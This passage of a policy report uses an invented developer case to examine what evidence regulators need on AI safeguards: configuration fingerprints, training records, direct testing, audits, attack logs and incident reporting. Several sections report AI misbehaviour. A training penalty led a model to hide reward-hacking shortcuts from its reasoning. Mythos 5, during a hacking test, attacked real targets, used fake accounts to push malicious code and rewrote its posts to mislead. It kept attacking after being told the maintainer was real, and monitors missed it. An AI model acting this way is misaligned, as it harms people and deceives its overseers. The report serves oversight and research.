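V identifies the whole configuration. If every red-team result and every release in the version history lists its V, an official can match tests to products by comparing two numbers. In Pellworth's case, no August result would match the configuration of 1 September. The official could then use the separate fingerprints to see which components differed. This matters because V changes whenever anyone adds an exempt account or corrects a typo in the system prompt.

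The history itself needs protection against later editing. Each entry can include the fingerprint of the one before it:

Eₙ = h( Vₙ ‖ detailsₙ ‖ Eₙ₋₁ )

If someone deletes the entry for 30 August, every later fingerprint stops matching. Pellworth controls the whole chain and could rebuild it from that point, so it should also send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every day or week. This would reveal nothing about its filters, because nobody can work out the contents from the fingerprint.

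A matching fingerprint proves that two sets of files are identical, but a company's server could report one configuration while running another. Someone has to inspect the server to rule that out. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so the same version can pass a test and later fail it. And a fingerprint is no help if Pellworth has deleted the files, so retention rules are important.

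### A tester who could not check the final version

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes an example of the matching problem. After the UK AI Security Institute broke the model's hacking safeguards in six hours, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not verify that the final configuration worked, because the version OpenAI had provided had what the company calls a "configuration issue". The institute gave the same account, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

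OpenAI also reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak from its separate campaigns with external red-teamers. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't fill the gap because it doesn't cover the jailbreak the institute found or any new attack.

On this record, the institute's test supports a finding about an earlier configuration, and the evidence for the launch configuration comes from OpenAI. A regulator shouldn't conclude that the final safeguards failed, because nobody has shown that. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the problem. A less candid developer could have written only that it worked with the institute and then updated its safeguards, and readers would have assumed the institute had approved the result.

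Comparing fingerprints before the test might have caught the problem. It would also make some of the card's other wording easier to check. OpenAI gave the institute a "representative" launch checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the model that OpenAI considered close enough to the released one. OpenAI may well be right, but outsiders could judge for themselves if they had a list of the components that differed.

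### What the Code requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to describe in the Model Report every version of the model that they sell or use, including differences in safeguards and risks. They must also provide the system prompt and list the foreseeable conditions under which their argument that the risk is acceptable would no longer hold. A careful developer would include a filter setting in that list, such as "if the biology threshold rises above 0.60". Someone at Pellworth would then have had to reconsider the argument on 30 August.

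Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that argument. The Code's examples include:

- a condition on the developer's own list coming true
- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
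- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new developments suggesting that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

If a deliberate change to the model triggers a report update, the developer must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. For other triggers, it has a "reasonable amount of time". The developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace them within a month. Each update includes a changelog with a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why. The developer gives the AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming it.

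The developer's safety framework needs a changelog of its own. This would reveal whether Pellworth had quietly softened its 48-hour promise after missing it.

These rules work reasonably well for the jailbreak of 28 September. A template that gets answers to 41 of 50 prohibited questions is a strong reason to think the risk assessment was wrong, so Pellworth should have updated its report soon afterwards. The rules work less well for smaller changes, such as exempting 340 accounts, which triggers an update only if it materially undermines the safety argument. Pellworth makes the initial judgement about whether it does. It's also unclear whether a filter setting counts as part of "a model" under the rule that updates must come before release. The Code's provisions are meant to be read in light of their purpose, which favours including filters, but a developer could argue otherwise.

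The changelogs can't replace an engineering history because they record changes to reports and frameworks, and dozens of filter changes could fall between two editions. The Code also requires a detailed, up-to-date description of the safeguards. This shows the AI Office what is running now, but to rule on a dispute about 1 September, the office needs the description from that day. It should ask for the engineers' own change records, which release software usually creates automatically.

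### Why training records can matter too

Some important changes to a model happen during training, before there is a version customers could use. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The monitoring works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and a mistake in training can weaken that link.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such a mistake at Google. Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng,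 2026).

During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in its reasoning. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs in the solutions, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

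A regulator reading the finished model's reasoning would have trouble telling whether the model rarely takes shortcuts or takes them without mentioning them, because the reasoning can look equally clean in both cases. Testers could set tasks with tempting shortcuts and check the solutions directly, but they would need to suspect a problem first. A training record would give them a reason to suspect one. For each training run, it should state which text the scoring process could see, whether any penalty applied to the reasoning, and when staff discovered any mistake.

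The record may have to cover models earlier than the one in dispute. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes similar accidents at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It warns that if a developer uses an affected model's reasoning to start training a later model, the later model could partly inherit the problem. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on monitoring the reasoning, so the accidents weakened the company's safety claims less than they could have. The AI Office should ask for training records when a developer's claim depends on readable reasoning, and usually doesn't need them when it doesn't.

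An accidental penalty does not prove that a model's reasoning is misleading. Google's run was small and not part of any production model, so its figures are not evidence of how Gemini 4 Argon behaves. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought* describes earlier research as inconsistent on whether training with such a penalty makes reasoning harder to monitor. The Code covers the issue only briefly, giving a model's reasoning becoming less legible to humans as an example of what a Model Report might disclose.

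### Testing the model directly

A regulator might hope to skip most of this paperwork by testing the model directly. Officials can trust a test they ran themselves, while developers may write their own records badly or dishonestly.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, and demand access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. It can evaluate a model to check compliance only when the information it has requested is insufficient, but this condition doesn't apply when it investigates systemic risks.

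Article 2 of the European Commission's 2026 procedural regulation lets the Commission request the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission may also inspect and change the system's state while using it. Testers could then switch off one safeguard at a time and see which layers each attack gets past, which would help the office find out whether Pellworth's refusal training and filters fail on the same attacks. The Commission's decision must specify the means, conditions and deadline for access. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of attempts.

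The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's use, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise Pellworth could watch the attacks arrive and patch its filters against them. But account monitoring depends on logs, so switching them all off would disable one of the safeguards under test. The Commission could test the filters with logging off, then test account monitoring with the normal logs on. It should keep its own complete log in both cases, since Pellworth will want to challenge the results.

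Even staff-level access doesn't guarantee that the Commission is testing what customers use. With access to the hosting infrastructure, officials can compute the fingerprints of the running files. They can also buy an ordinary subscription, send the same prompts and compare the answers. If the Commission closed the case because Pellworth had supplied a stricter version for the evaluation, it could reopen it, since the regulation allows this when the decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

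### Who the experts may be

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission, and any contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare interests, stay independent throughout and protect confidential material.

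Under the regulation, these contracts are a factor to consider but don't automatically disqualify an expert. That is probably wise, because many of the people who are good at breaking filters have done so for a developer within the past year, and a strict ban might leave the Commission with experts who have never broken one. But the rule also gives Pellworth room to object. A provider may submit reasoned objections to an expert, and the Commission may dismiss the expert if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. This standard is high, so a provider can't easily delay a case by objecting to everyone.

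The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list that it draws up after such a call, or through public procurement. It can also directly appoint members of the scientific panel set up under the AI Act. The list and the panel will be most useful in an urgent case, because a new call takes time.

### What a new test cannot recover

Suppose the AI Office's experts test Pellworth's current filter in December and find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. This would be good evidence on whether Pellworth needs to do more now, but it would hardly help in judging the claim of 1 September, because the filter has changed since then.

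If Pellworth has kept build 4.0, the experts can test that too. Say they ask it each of the 500 questions from August once and get 43 useful answers, where Pellworth's file has ten. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise by chance only a few times in a million. The office can't tell from the test alone whether Pellworth invented its figure, graded too generously or tested a different filter. The version history suggests the last explanation, and the estimate of up to 45 answers fits it well. The difference matters when the Commission sets a fine, because releasing a loosened filter without a new test is careless, while making up a result is fraud.

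Some parts of the September system may be impossible to restore. Account monitoring relied on the staff on duty, the rules they followed and the other traffic they were watching, and a saved copy of the filter includes none of these.

A December test of the September filter also can't show how hard the filter was to break in September. The testers now know that a universal jailbreak exists, and some may have worked out roughly how it functions, so they'll probably find one faster than a team without that knowledge. The contractors' progress in August is better evidence of the effort needed at the time. One of them reached 14 of 20 questions on the last afternoon.

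Testing the model cannot reveal who attacked it in the past. If a stranger used the same template on 20 September, the traces are in Pellworth's logs, not in the filter. Testing also cannot show what Pellworth knew, because build 4.0 behaves the same way whether its makers believed it was strong or had just read a report that it was failing. To establish what they knew, the office needs the dated entries in the version history, including the reasons given and who signed them.

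The Commission's testing powers are still useful for checking the records. A developer that knows officials can re-run its tests has a good reason not to exaggerate. Officials can re-run the tests behind a sample of the results in the file, and if they get the same results, they can place more trust in the entries they cannot test.

### Audit reports as evidence

Pellworth may offer a third kind of evidence, a report from an outside auditor who has examined its records and systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define such an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep and secure access to non-public information to do this. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because a conclusion that is true of one component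 may not be true of the whole. An auditor who tested only Pellworth's filter software would miss the salespeople exempting accounts from it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely less on what the company tells them as the levels rise. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more non-public information. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors can rule out material deception by the company only at Level 4.

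A regulator should therefore be careful about using an audit to settle an accusation of concealment. If the researchers say Pellworth hid a bad test result, a clean level 1 report doesn't disprove it, because the auditor may have seen only what Pellworth chose to provide. The same report would be quite good evidence on a less contentious question, such as whether Pellworth has a working procedure for handling jailbreak reports.

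Like test results, audits go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they fail. Slow-changing matters such as governance would get periodic reviews, major releases and incidents would trigger new ones, and automated checks would monitor for configuration changes. If an auditor had approved Pellworth's filters on 25 August on condition that the biology threshold stayed at 0.60, the approval would have lapsed five days later, before launch.

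### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House's July text of the FRONTIER Act would make some of these ideas law. It provides for two kinds of outside examiner, which differ from the Commission's experts in who appoints them and what they examine.

| | Commission's expert | Licensed verifier | Compliance auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | EU rules in force | US proposal | US proposal |
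| Who appoints | The Commission | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer |
| What they examine | Whatever the Commission's evaluation covers | Whether protection is adequate | Whether the developer followed its framework |
| Access | Up to everything employees have | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | The same, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking |
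| When | When the Commission decides | Report at least every six months | Every year |

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods for approval. The government would have to revoke the licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main way of holding them accountable.

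Letting developers choose their verifier is a weakness because they may prefer the most lenient one, even if every licensed organisation meets the minimum standard. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The bill forbids developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the audit's result, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired has the same reason to be lenient as Pellworth's red-teaming firm.

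The bill handles outdated findings better than most existing arrangements. If a verifier decides that new information or a material change has invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it must tell the government and the developer within seven days. The government could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, check repairs or examine a substantial modification. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights, that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Raising a filter threshold may not qualify. The regulator would write detailed criteria and could settle this by including any change that loosens a safeguard.

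The most useful provision for a disputed claim requires a verifier to describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information. The bill doesn't explicitly require this of compliance auditors, though they must describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. Without a statement of these limits, a reader can't tell whether an auditor looked for late changes and found none, or never saw the change log. If Pellworth's verifier wrote that the company had provided no filter history from before 1 September, a regulator would know that the report didn't cover the change of 30 August and would know which entries to demand.

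## Attack logs and incident data

Pellworth paid its contractors a day rate to attack its filters during working hours, using assigned questions. Real attackers choose their own questions, open new accounts when they lose one, and share what works. There may also be far more of them. A method that succeeds once in 20,000 tries would probably not have succeeded in the contractors' 3,000 attempts, but it would succeed about 50 times in a million attempts by the public.

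Records from live use also show how the company responds. They can establish how long an account stayed open after it received a dangerous answer, and whether its owner came back under another name. For Pellworth, they can show how many answers the researchers' template produced between 28 September, when the company confirmed it, and the repair on 9 October. Pellworth had promised to restrict the model within 48 hours, so the number of usable answers after the 48th hour is the best available measure of the delay's effect.

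### What a log entry should contain

Suppose the AI Office demands Pellworth's attack log and finds that a stranger used the same template eight days before the researchers reported it. The entry below is invented, like the rest of the case.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 September 2026, 14:07:31 UTC | Whether the attack came before the repair |
| Account and conversation | Account 7f3a, message 12 of 31 | Whether one person spread a procedure over many questions |
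| Version | Fingerprint of the configuration with filter build 4.0 | Which safeguards the request met |
| Input and output | Encrypted full text, with a fingerprint of each | What the person asked and received |
| Filter scores | Input 0.22; output 0.68, against a threshold of 0.75 | How close the filters came to stopping it |
| Action | Answered in full | What the safeguards did |
| Human review | 2 October: graded as a usable step; account suspended | When the company knew |

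The output score counts against Pellworth because the threshold was 0.60 until 30 August, so the filter that the contractors tested would have cut off this answer. The review date is more damaging, because somebody at Pellworth knew by 2 October that a member of the public had used the template, and the company still left its biology answers unrestricted for another week.

The entry exists only because Pellworth logged a request that its filters let through. A log of blocked requests, which a developer may think of as the attack log, takes much less storage but leaves out every attack that worked. Without scores for the requests that passed, no one can work out later what a different threshold would have stopped.

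Some developers may prefer to protect users' privacy by keeping only fingerprints of the text, but these are nearly useless for finding attacks. Each use of the template contained a different question, so each would have a different fingerprint. An investigator also needs the text itself to judge whether the answer of 20 September was dangerous.

### Intact logs with missing entries

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the system wrote them, and it is complete if it has an entry for every event it should cover. The chained fingerprints that can protect a version history also protect a log's integrity, but they don't ensure completeness. If the system never logged an event, the chain simply links the entries before and after it, and still verifies.

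Zhao shows this with the firm whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's March log has a chain of fingerprints and a signature, and both pass inspection. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The permission server has no approval for that email, but the policy covers only what the agent sent, and the gateway didn't record which program was using the account. An auditor has to call that email undecidable and ask the firm to have its gateway identify the sender in future.

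An outside body that held copies of the log's cryptographic hashes could have caught the firm rewriting old entries. But only a second record, written by another system, could reveal an email that the agent never logged.

Zhao constructed this case for teaching. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with real harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent and log what it did. They made one harness keep a false log in 28 runs, leaving out one of the model's replies in half of them and adding a made-up sentence in the other half. The log's chain of fingerprints verified all 28 times. Careful reading didn't help much. When Dai and colleagues altered single entries in 115 other logs, panels of three people spotted 37 percent of the altered copies. The AI reader that was best at telling altered logs from clean ones spotted 49 percent.

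A second record worked far better. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness, at the points where the harness calls the model and acts on its surroundings, and compared it with the log to find entries that had been left out or made up. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had lost some of the model's actions from its logs in 19 of 28 runs when run as released. These were coding agents on small tasks, so the rates might differ for a chatbot with millions of users, but the SWE-agent result shows that a log can be incomplete without anyone being dishonest.

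Pellworth's billing system could be a second record, since it counts requests in order to charge for them. Suppose it shows 6,000 more answers on 20 September than the output filter's log does, nearly all of them for the 340 university accounts that Pellworth exempted from the filter three days earlier. The filter writes the log, so the log omits these accounts, which have the least protection, even though nobody hid anything.

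Pellworth runs both systems, and a determined company could edit both. Records that outsiders hold are harder to manipulate. The researchers have dated transcripts of their own attack, so the AI Office can check that each request appears in Pellworth's log with the right time and answer. If any are missing, Pellworth has to explain why, and the office should consider whether other entries are missing too.

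### Attacks that nobody noticed

A filter, a monitoring program or a member of staff has to recognise each attack in a log. An attack that all of them miss looks like ordinary use, even in a complete log. Attack counts therefore include only detected attacks, and they are least reliable when the safeguards are failing.

In this invented example, a new way of disguising harmful requests starts to spread among a developer's users in the second month, while a growing number of people keep trying the old tricks.

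| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 950 | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| Successful attacks noticed afterwards | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks nobody noticed | 20 | 170 | 570 |
| Share blocked, according to the log | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| True share blocked | 95% | 87% | 75% |

Undetected successful attacks grew more than 28-fold between the first month and the third, and a quarter of all attacks now succeed. Yet the developer can truthfully report that it blocked almost twice as many attacks in the third month as in the first, and that known successes didn't rise. Judging by its log, the safeguard appears to have improved slightly.

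Real figures for blocked attacks would be even harder to interpret, because filters also block innocent people. If a million legitimate biology conversations took place in the third month and the filter wrongly blocked 1 percent of them, the log would hold 11,800 blocks, of which only 1,800 were attacks. A press release claiming 11,800 thwarted attacks would exaggerate the true number more than sixfold. The regulator needs the human-review field, at least for a random sample of blocks, before it can use such a figure.

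Planted attacks would expose the problem in the table. An outside laboratory could send, for example, 200 attacks a month through ordinary accounts without telling the monitoring staff which ones. If the planted attacks resemble the real ones, about 50 would succeed in the third month, and staff would notice two or three of those. A developer that notices 5 percent of planted successes and has 30 real successes on file has probably had about 600. With so few planted successes noticed, that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but it would still be much closer to the truth than 30. The method's main weakness is that the laboratory can only plant attacks it knows about, so it has to keep up with the attacks people are sharing.

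Random review of traffic that no filter flagged can find unknown attack methods, but it is slow. In the third month, only about one unflagged conversation in 1,700 was a successful attack, so reviewers would have to read some 5,200 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. They can read fewer by concentrating on answers that scored just below the threshold. If 400 of the 570 successful attacks were among 20,000 such conversations, a sample of 150 would give the same chance. Part of the sample should still come from all unflagged traffic, because the most dangerous disguise is one that the filter scores near zero.

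Searching transcripts with an AI model takes less effort than reading them, but it can miss incidents. This happened when Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had attacked real systems during hacking tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, and the company disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic later reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found them in August while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had its Claude model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is only partly reassuring, because a search that misses half of all incidents would still have a one in sixteen chance of finding all four known ones. Planting a few dozen fake incidents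 among the transcripts would have been a stronger check.

Outside reports are the last safeguard against this bias, and Pellworth has already received one. If its monitoring flagged none of the researchers' 41 successes before they reported them, the AI Office can infer almost nothing from the lack of other flags about how many other times the template was used. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives examples of ways to monitor a model after release, including anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and watching public forums. It doesn't mention planted attacks or random review of unflagged traffic among them. But these are only examples, so the AI Office can still ask a developer whether it does either, and give its attack counts little weight if it does neither.

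### What developers must report, and when

Developers have to tell the authorities about the worst events without waiting for a request.

| | EU Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A serious incident in which the model was involved | A "critical safety incident", in most cases one that caused death, injury or catastrophic harm | Much the same as California |
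| First report due | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Applies to Pellworth's September events | Yes | Yes | No, in force from 1 January 2027 |

A full report under the Code has nine items:

1. when the incident started and ended
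2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. which model was involved
5. what material there is on the model's involvement
6. what the developer has done or will do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, covering the inputs, the outputs and any safeguard that failed or that someone got around
9. patterns from monitoring that may be connected, such as data on near misses.

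The first report needs only items 1 to 7. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must report what it has learned at least every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. The two items most useful in a dispute about safeguards can therefore arrive last, possibly months after the event. California requires much less: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

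Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that doesn't look for incidents will seldom report late. The Code partly compensates by requiring signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report. The regulator can also compare the date of the first report with the review dates in the log. If on 2 October a reviewer at Pellworth had connected an answer to a death, the ten-day period would have started then, even if management preferred a different date.

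According to one of the Code's recitals, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. If the AI Office held the number of reports against developers, those with the best monitoring would look worst, and all developers would have a reason to monitor less.

The stranger's conversation of 20 September was probably a near miss, assuming nobody went on to make anything. The Code doesn't require a separate report of a near miss, but a developer may have to reassess its safety framework and update its Model Report because of one. Data on near misses also belongs in item 9 if a connected serious incident occurs. So unless it asks, the AI Office might first learn of the conversation from a changelog. The state laws are narrower. California generally requires actual harm. Its main exception is for a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially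 higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke this. Jailbreaking a filter without hurting anyone doesn't trigger a report there.

The lack of data on near misses matters because they are much more common than disasters and provide most of the information about whether a safeguard is getting weaker. A monthly count of near misses, with the counting method, would be more useful to a regulator than a detailed report on a rare injury.

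### Few incidents, three explanations

For biological weapons, the fact that nobody has been hurt is very weak evidence that safeguards work, though Pellworth will probably cite it. In the earlier example that converted hours of attack into risk, an assistant with no safeguards led to 0.1 successful attacks a year, so about 90 in 100 years would pass without one. If safeguards halved the rate, 95 in 100 would. A year without an attack is almost equally likely in both cases, so it barely helps to distinguish a guarded model from an unguarded one.

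Counts of lesser events, such as jailbreaks that got a usable answer, are large enough to compare. But a low count can mean that the safeguard is good, that few people use the model for biology, or that the company is bad at detecting these events. Suppose Pellworth and its rival Tarnbrook report these figures for the same month.

| | Pellworth | Tarnbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks noticed | 2 | 20 |
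| Biology conversations | 1 million | 4 million |
| Share of planted successes noticed | 5% | 80% |
| Estimated successful attacks | 40 | 25 |
| Estimate per million conversations | 40 | 6 |

Pellworth reported a tenth as many successful attacks, but its rate looks more than six times as high after adjusting for use and detection. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two noticed attacks, so chance alone could put Pellworth's true number anywhere from about 5 to 145. Pellworth might also attract more attackers, perhaps because its template was circulating, in which case a higher rate of successful attacks wouldn't prove that its filter was worse. To tell whether the filter or the number of attackers explains the difference, the AI Office would have to attack both filters itself under the same conditions. It can already conclude that the reported counts of 2 and 20 don't, on their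 own, show which safeguard is better.

### Replaying a transcript to test an explanation

A complete log can show what happened without showing why. To investigate why, investigators of this summer's hacking tests changed one thing in the record, reran the model from that point, and checked whether it did the same thing.

In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a hacking challenge in 122 runs. It deliberately left internet access on and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in ten of those runs, that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project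 and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless, which left a misleading account on the project's page. AISI could reconstruct the sequence of events because it had its own transcripts.

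The transcripts also included the model's written reasoning, in which it called the people it was targeting "personas" in the exercise. The charitable explanation is that the model sincerely believed this and would have stopped if it had known they were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated internet responses so that nobody could be harmed.

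When asked directly, the model usually answered with about four additions that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every sample with 16 additions. When the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This is strong evidence against an honest mistake, since removing the grounds for the mistake didn't stop the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was engaging in a form of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. The investigators suspect the cause was training that favoured finishing tasks, but they had too little information about the training to show this.

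Anthropic used the same technique on the incidents it had found in its own tests and revised its account as a result. In July it had said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. After replaying the transcripts, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said it believed. In the Mythos 5 incident, clearer signs that the situation was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had broken off its attack when it realised the target was real, which looks like good behaviour in a log, but it continued in most replays. A transcript records only one of many possible outcomes, so a near miss may have been luck.

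The company also tested whether its monitors would have caught these cases. Some of the monitors review a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Missing the most serious case is a small example of the bias in the invented table.

Replays are simulations, and a model may notice this, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of theirs. The same problem affects the comparison with newer models. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent. But the newer Anthropic models also showed much more awareness that they might be in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and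 Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. More simulations of the same kind are unlikely to settle the disagreement. Logs from ordinary use, where nobody is testing the model, would be better evidence.

The AI Office could replay Pellworth's records in the same way, and more easily, because a filter doesn't behave differently when it is being tested. It could run the stranger's conversation of 20 September through build 4.0 a hundred times at each of two thresholds, 0.75 and 0.60. If the dangerous answer usually gets past the filter at 0.75 but hardly ever at 0.60, the change that Pellworth made two days before launch explains the failure. If it usually gets past at both, the filter was too weak even at the setting the contractors tested. To run this test, the office needs the full text of the conversation and a working copy of the September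 filter.

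## How long records must be kept

By the time the AI Office asks for them, Pellworth may have deleted both the conversation and the September filter. Whether it was allowed to depends on three kinds of rule. A standing duty requires a developer to keep certain records for a set period, even if nobody has complained. A preservation order, which a court or regulator issues when a dispute has begun or looks likely, stops the developer from deleting material it could otherwise have deleted. Privacy law can create a duty to delete. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, and often gives people the right to have it erased sooner.

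Evidence can be lost within weeks. Suppose Pellworth deletes conversations after 30 days unless its staff have flagged them. On 28 September, when it confirmed the template, it still had every conversation since the launch. By 12 October, when the researchers published, it had lost the unflagged conversations from before 12 September. By 9 November it would have lost every unflagged conversation from before the repair. The stranger's conversation of 20 September survives because a reviewer flagged it on 2 October. If the AI Office asked in mid-November for records of attacks before the repair, it would get only those Pellworth had noticed, and nobody could count the rest.

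### Standing duties

None of the rules below that are in force, or soon will be, clearly requires a developer to keep all its raw red-team results or a complete attack log.

| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long | Raw results and attack logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, evaluations and safeguards | Detailed descriptions, including test results | At least 10 years from the model's release | Descriptions only |
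| EU Code, serious incidents | All relevant information gathered for incident reporting | At least 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later | Only what relates to a serious incident |
| California, SB 53 | Whatever the developer redacted from published documents | 5 years | Only if redacted |
| New York, amended RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same | 5 years | Only if redacted |
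| FRONTIER bill, compliance audits | The unredacted audit report | While a model is deployed, plus 5 years | No |
| FRONTIER bill, licensed verifiers | The unredacted assessment and the material supporting it | 5 years from the assessment | Yes, if they support the report |

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has the longest fixed period. Pellworth must keep a detailed description of its August test until at least 1 September 2036. But it could describe the method and the 2 percent failure rate in ten pages, then delete the 3,500 outputs that the rate is based on. It could also delete the filter, since the Code requires only a description of the safeguards, not a working copy. The Code doesn't specify whether signatories must keep old editions of these descriptions when they update them, and the AI Office should insist that they do.

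The Code requires developers to keep track of their reasons for relying on a state-of-the-art measure. This requirement comes after the ten-year rule and has no period of its own, so a developer could argue that it may discard the memo explaining why it chose its filters.

The five-year rule for incidents covers log entries that relate to a serious incident. The stranger's conversation was probably only a near miss, so Pellworth might not have to keep it. According to one of the Code's recitals, information about the events leading up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer learns of the incident, so developers should document it in advance. But neither of the Code's retention periods covers logs of ordinary use.

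Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer that redacts part of a published safety document must keep the redacted text for five years. New York's amended law has the same rule, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If Pellworth had published its contractors' report and redacted the template that got 14 of 20 answers, it would have to keep the template. But it published only one sentence and redacted nothing, so these rules don't require it to keep anything from the test.

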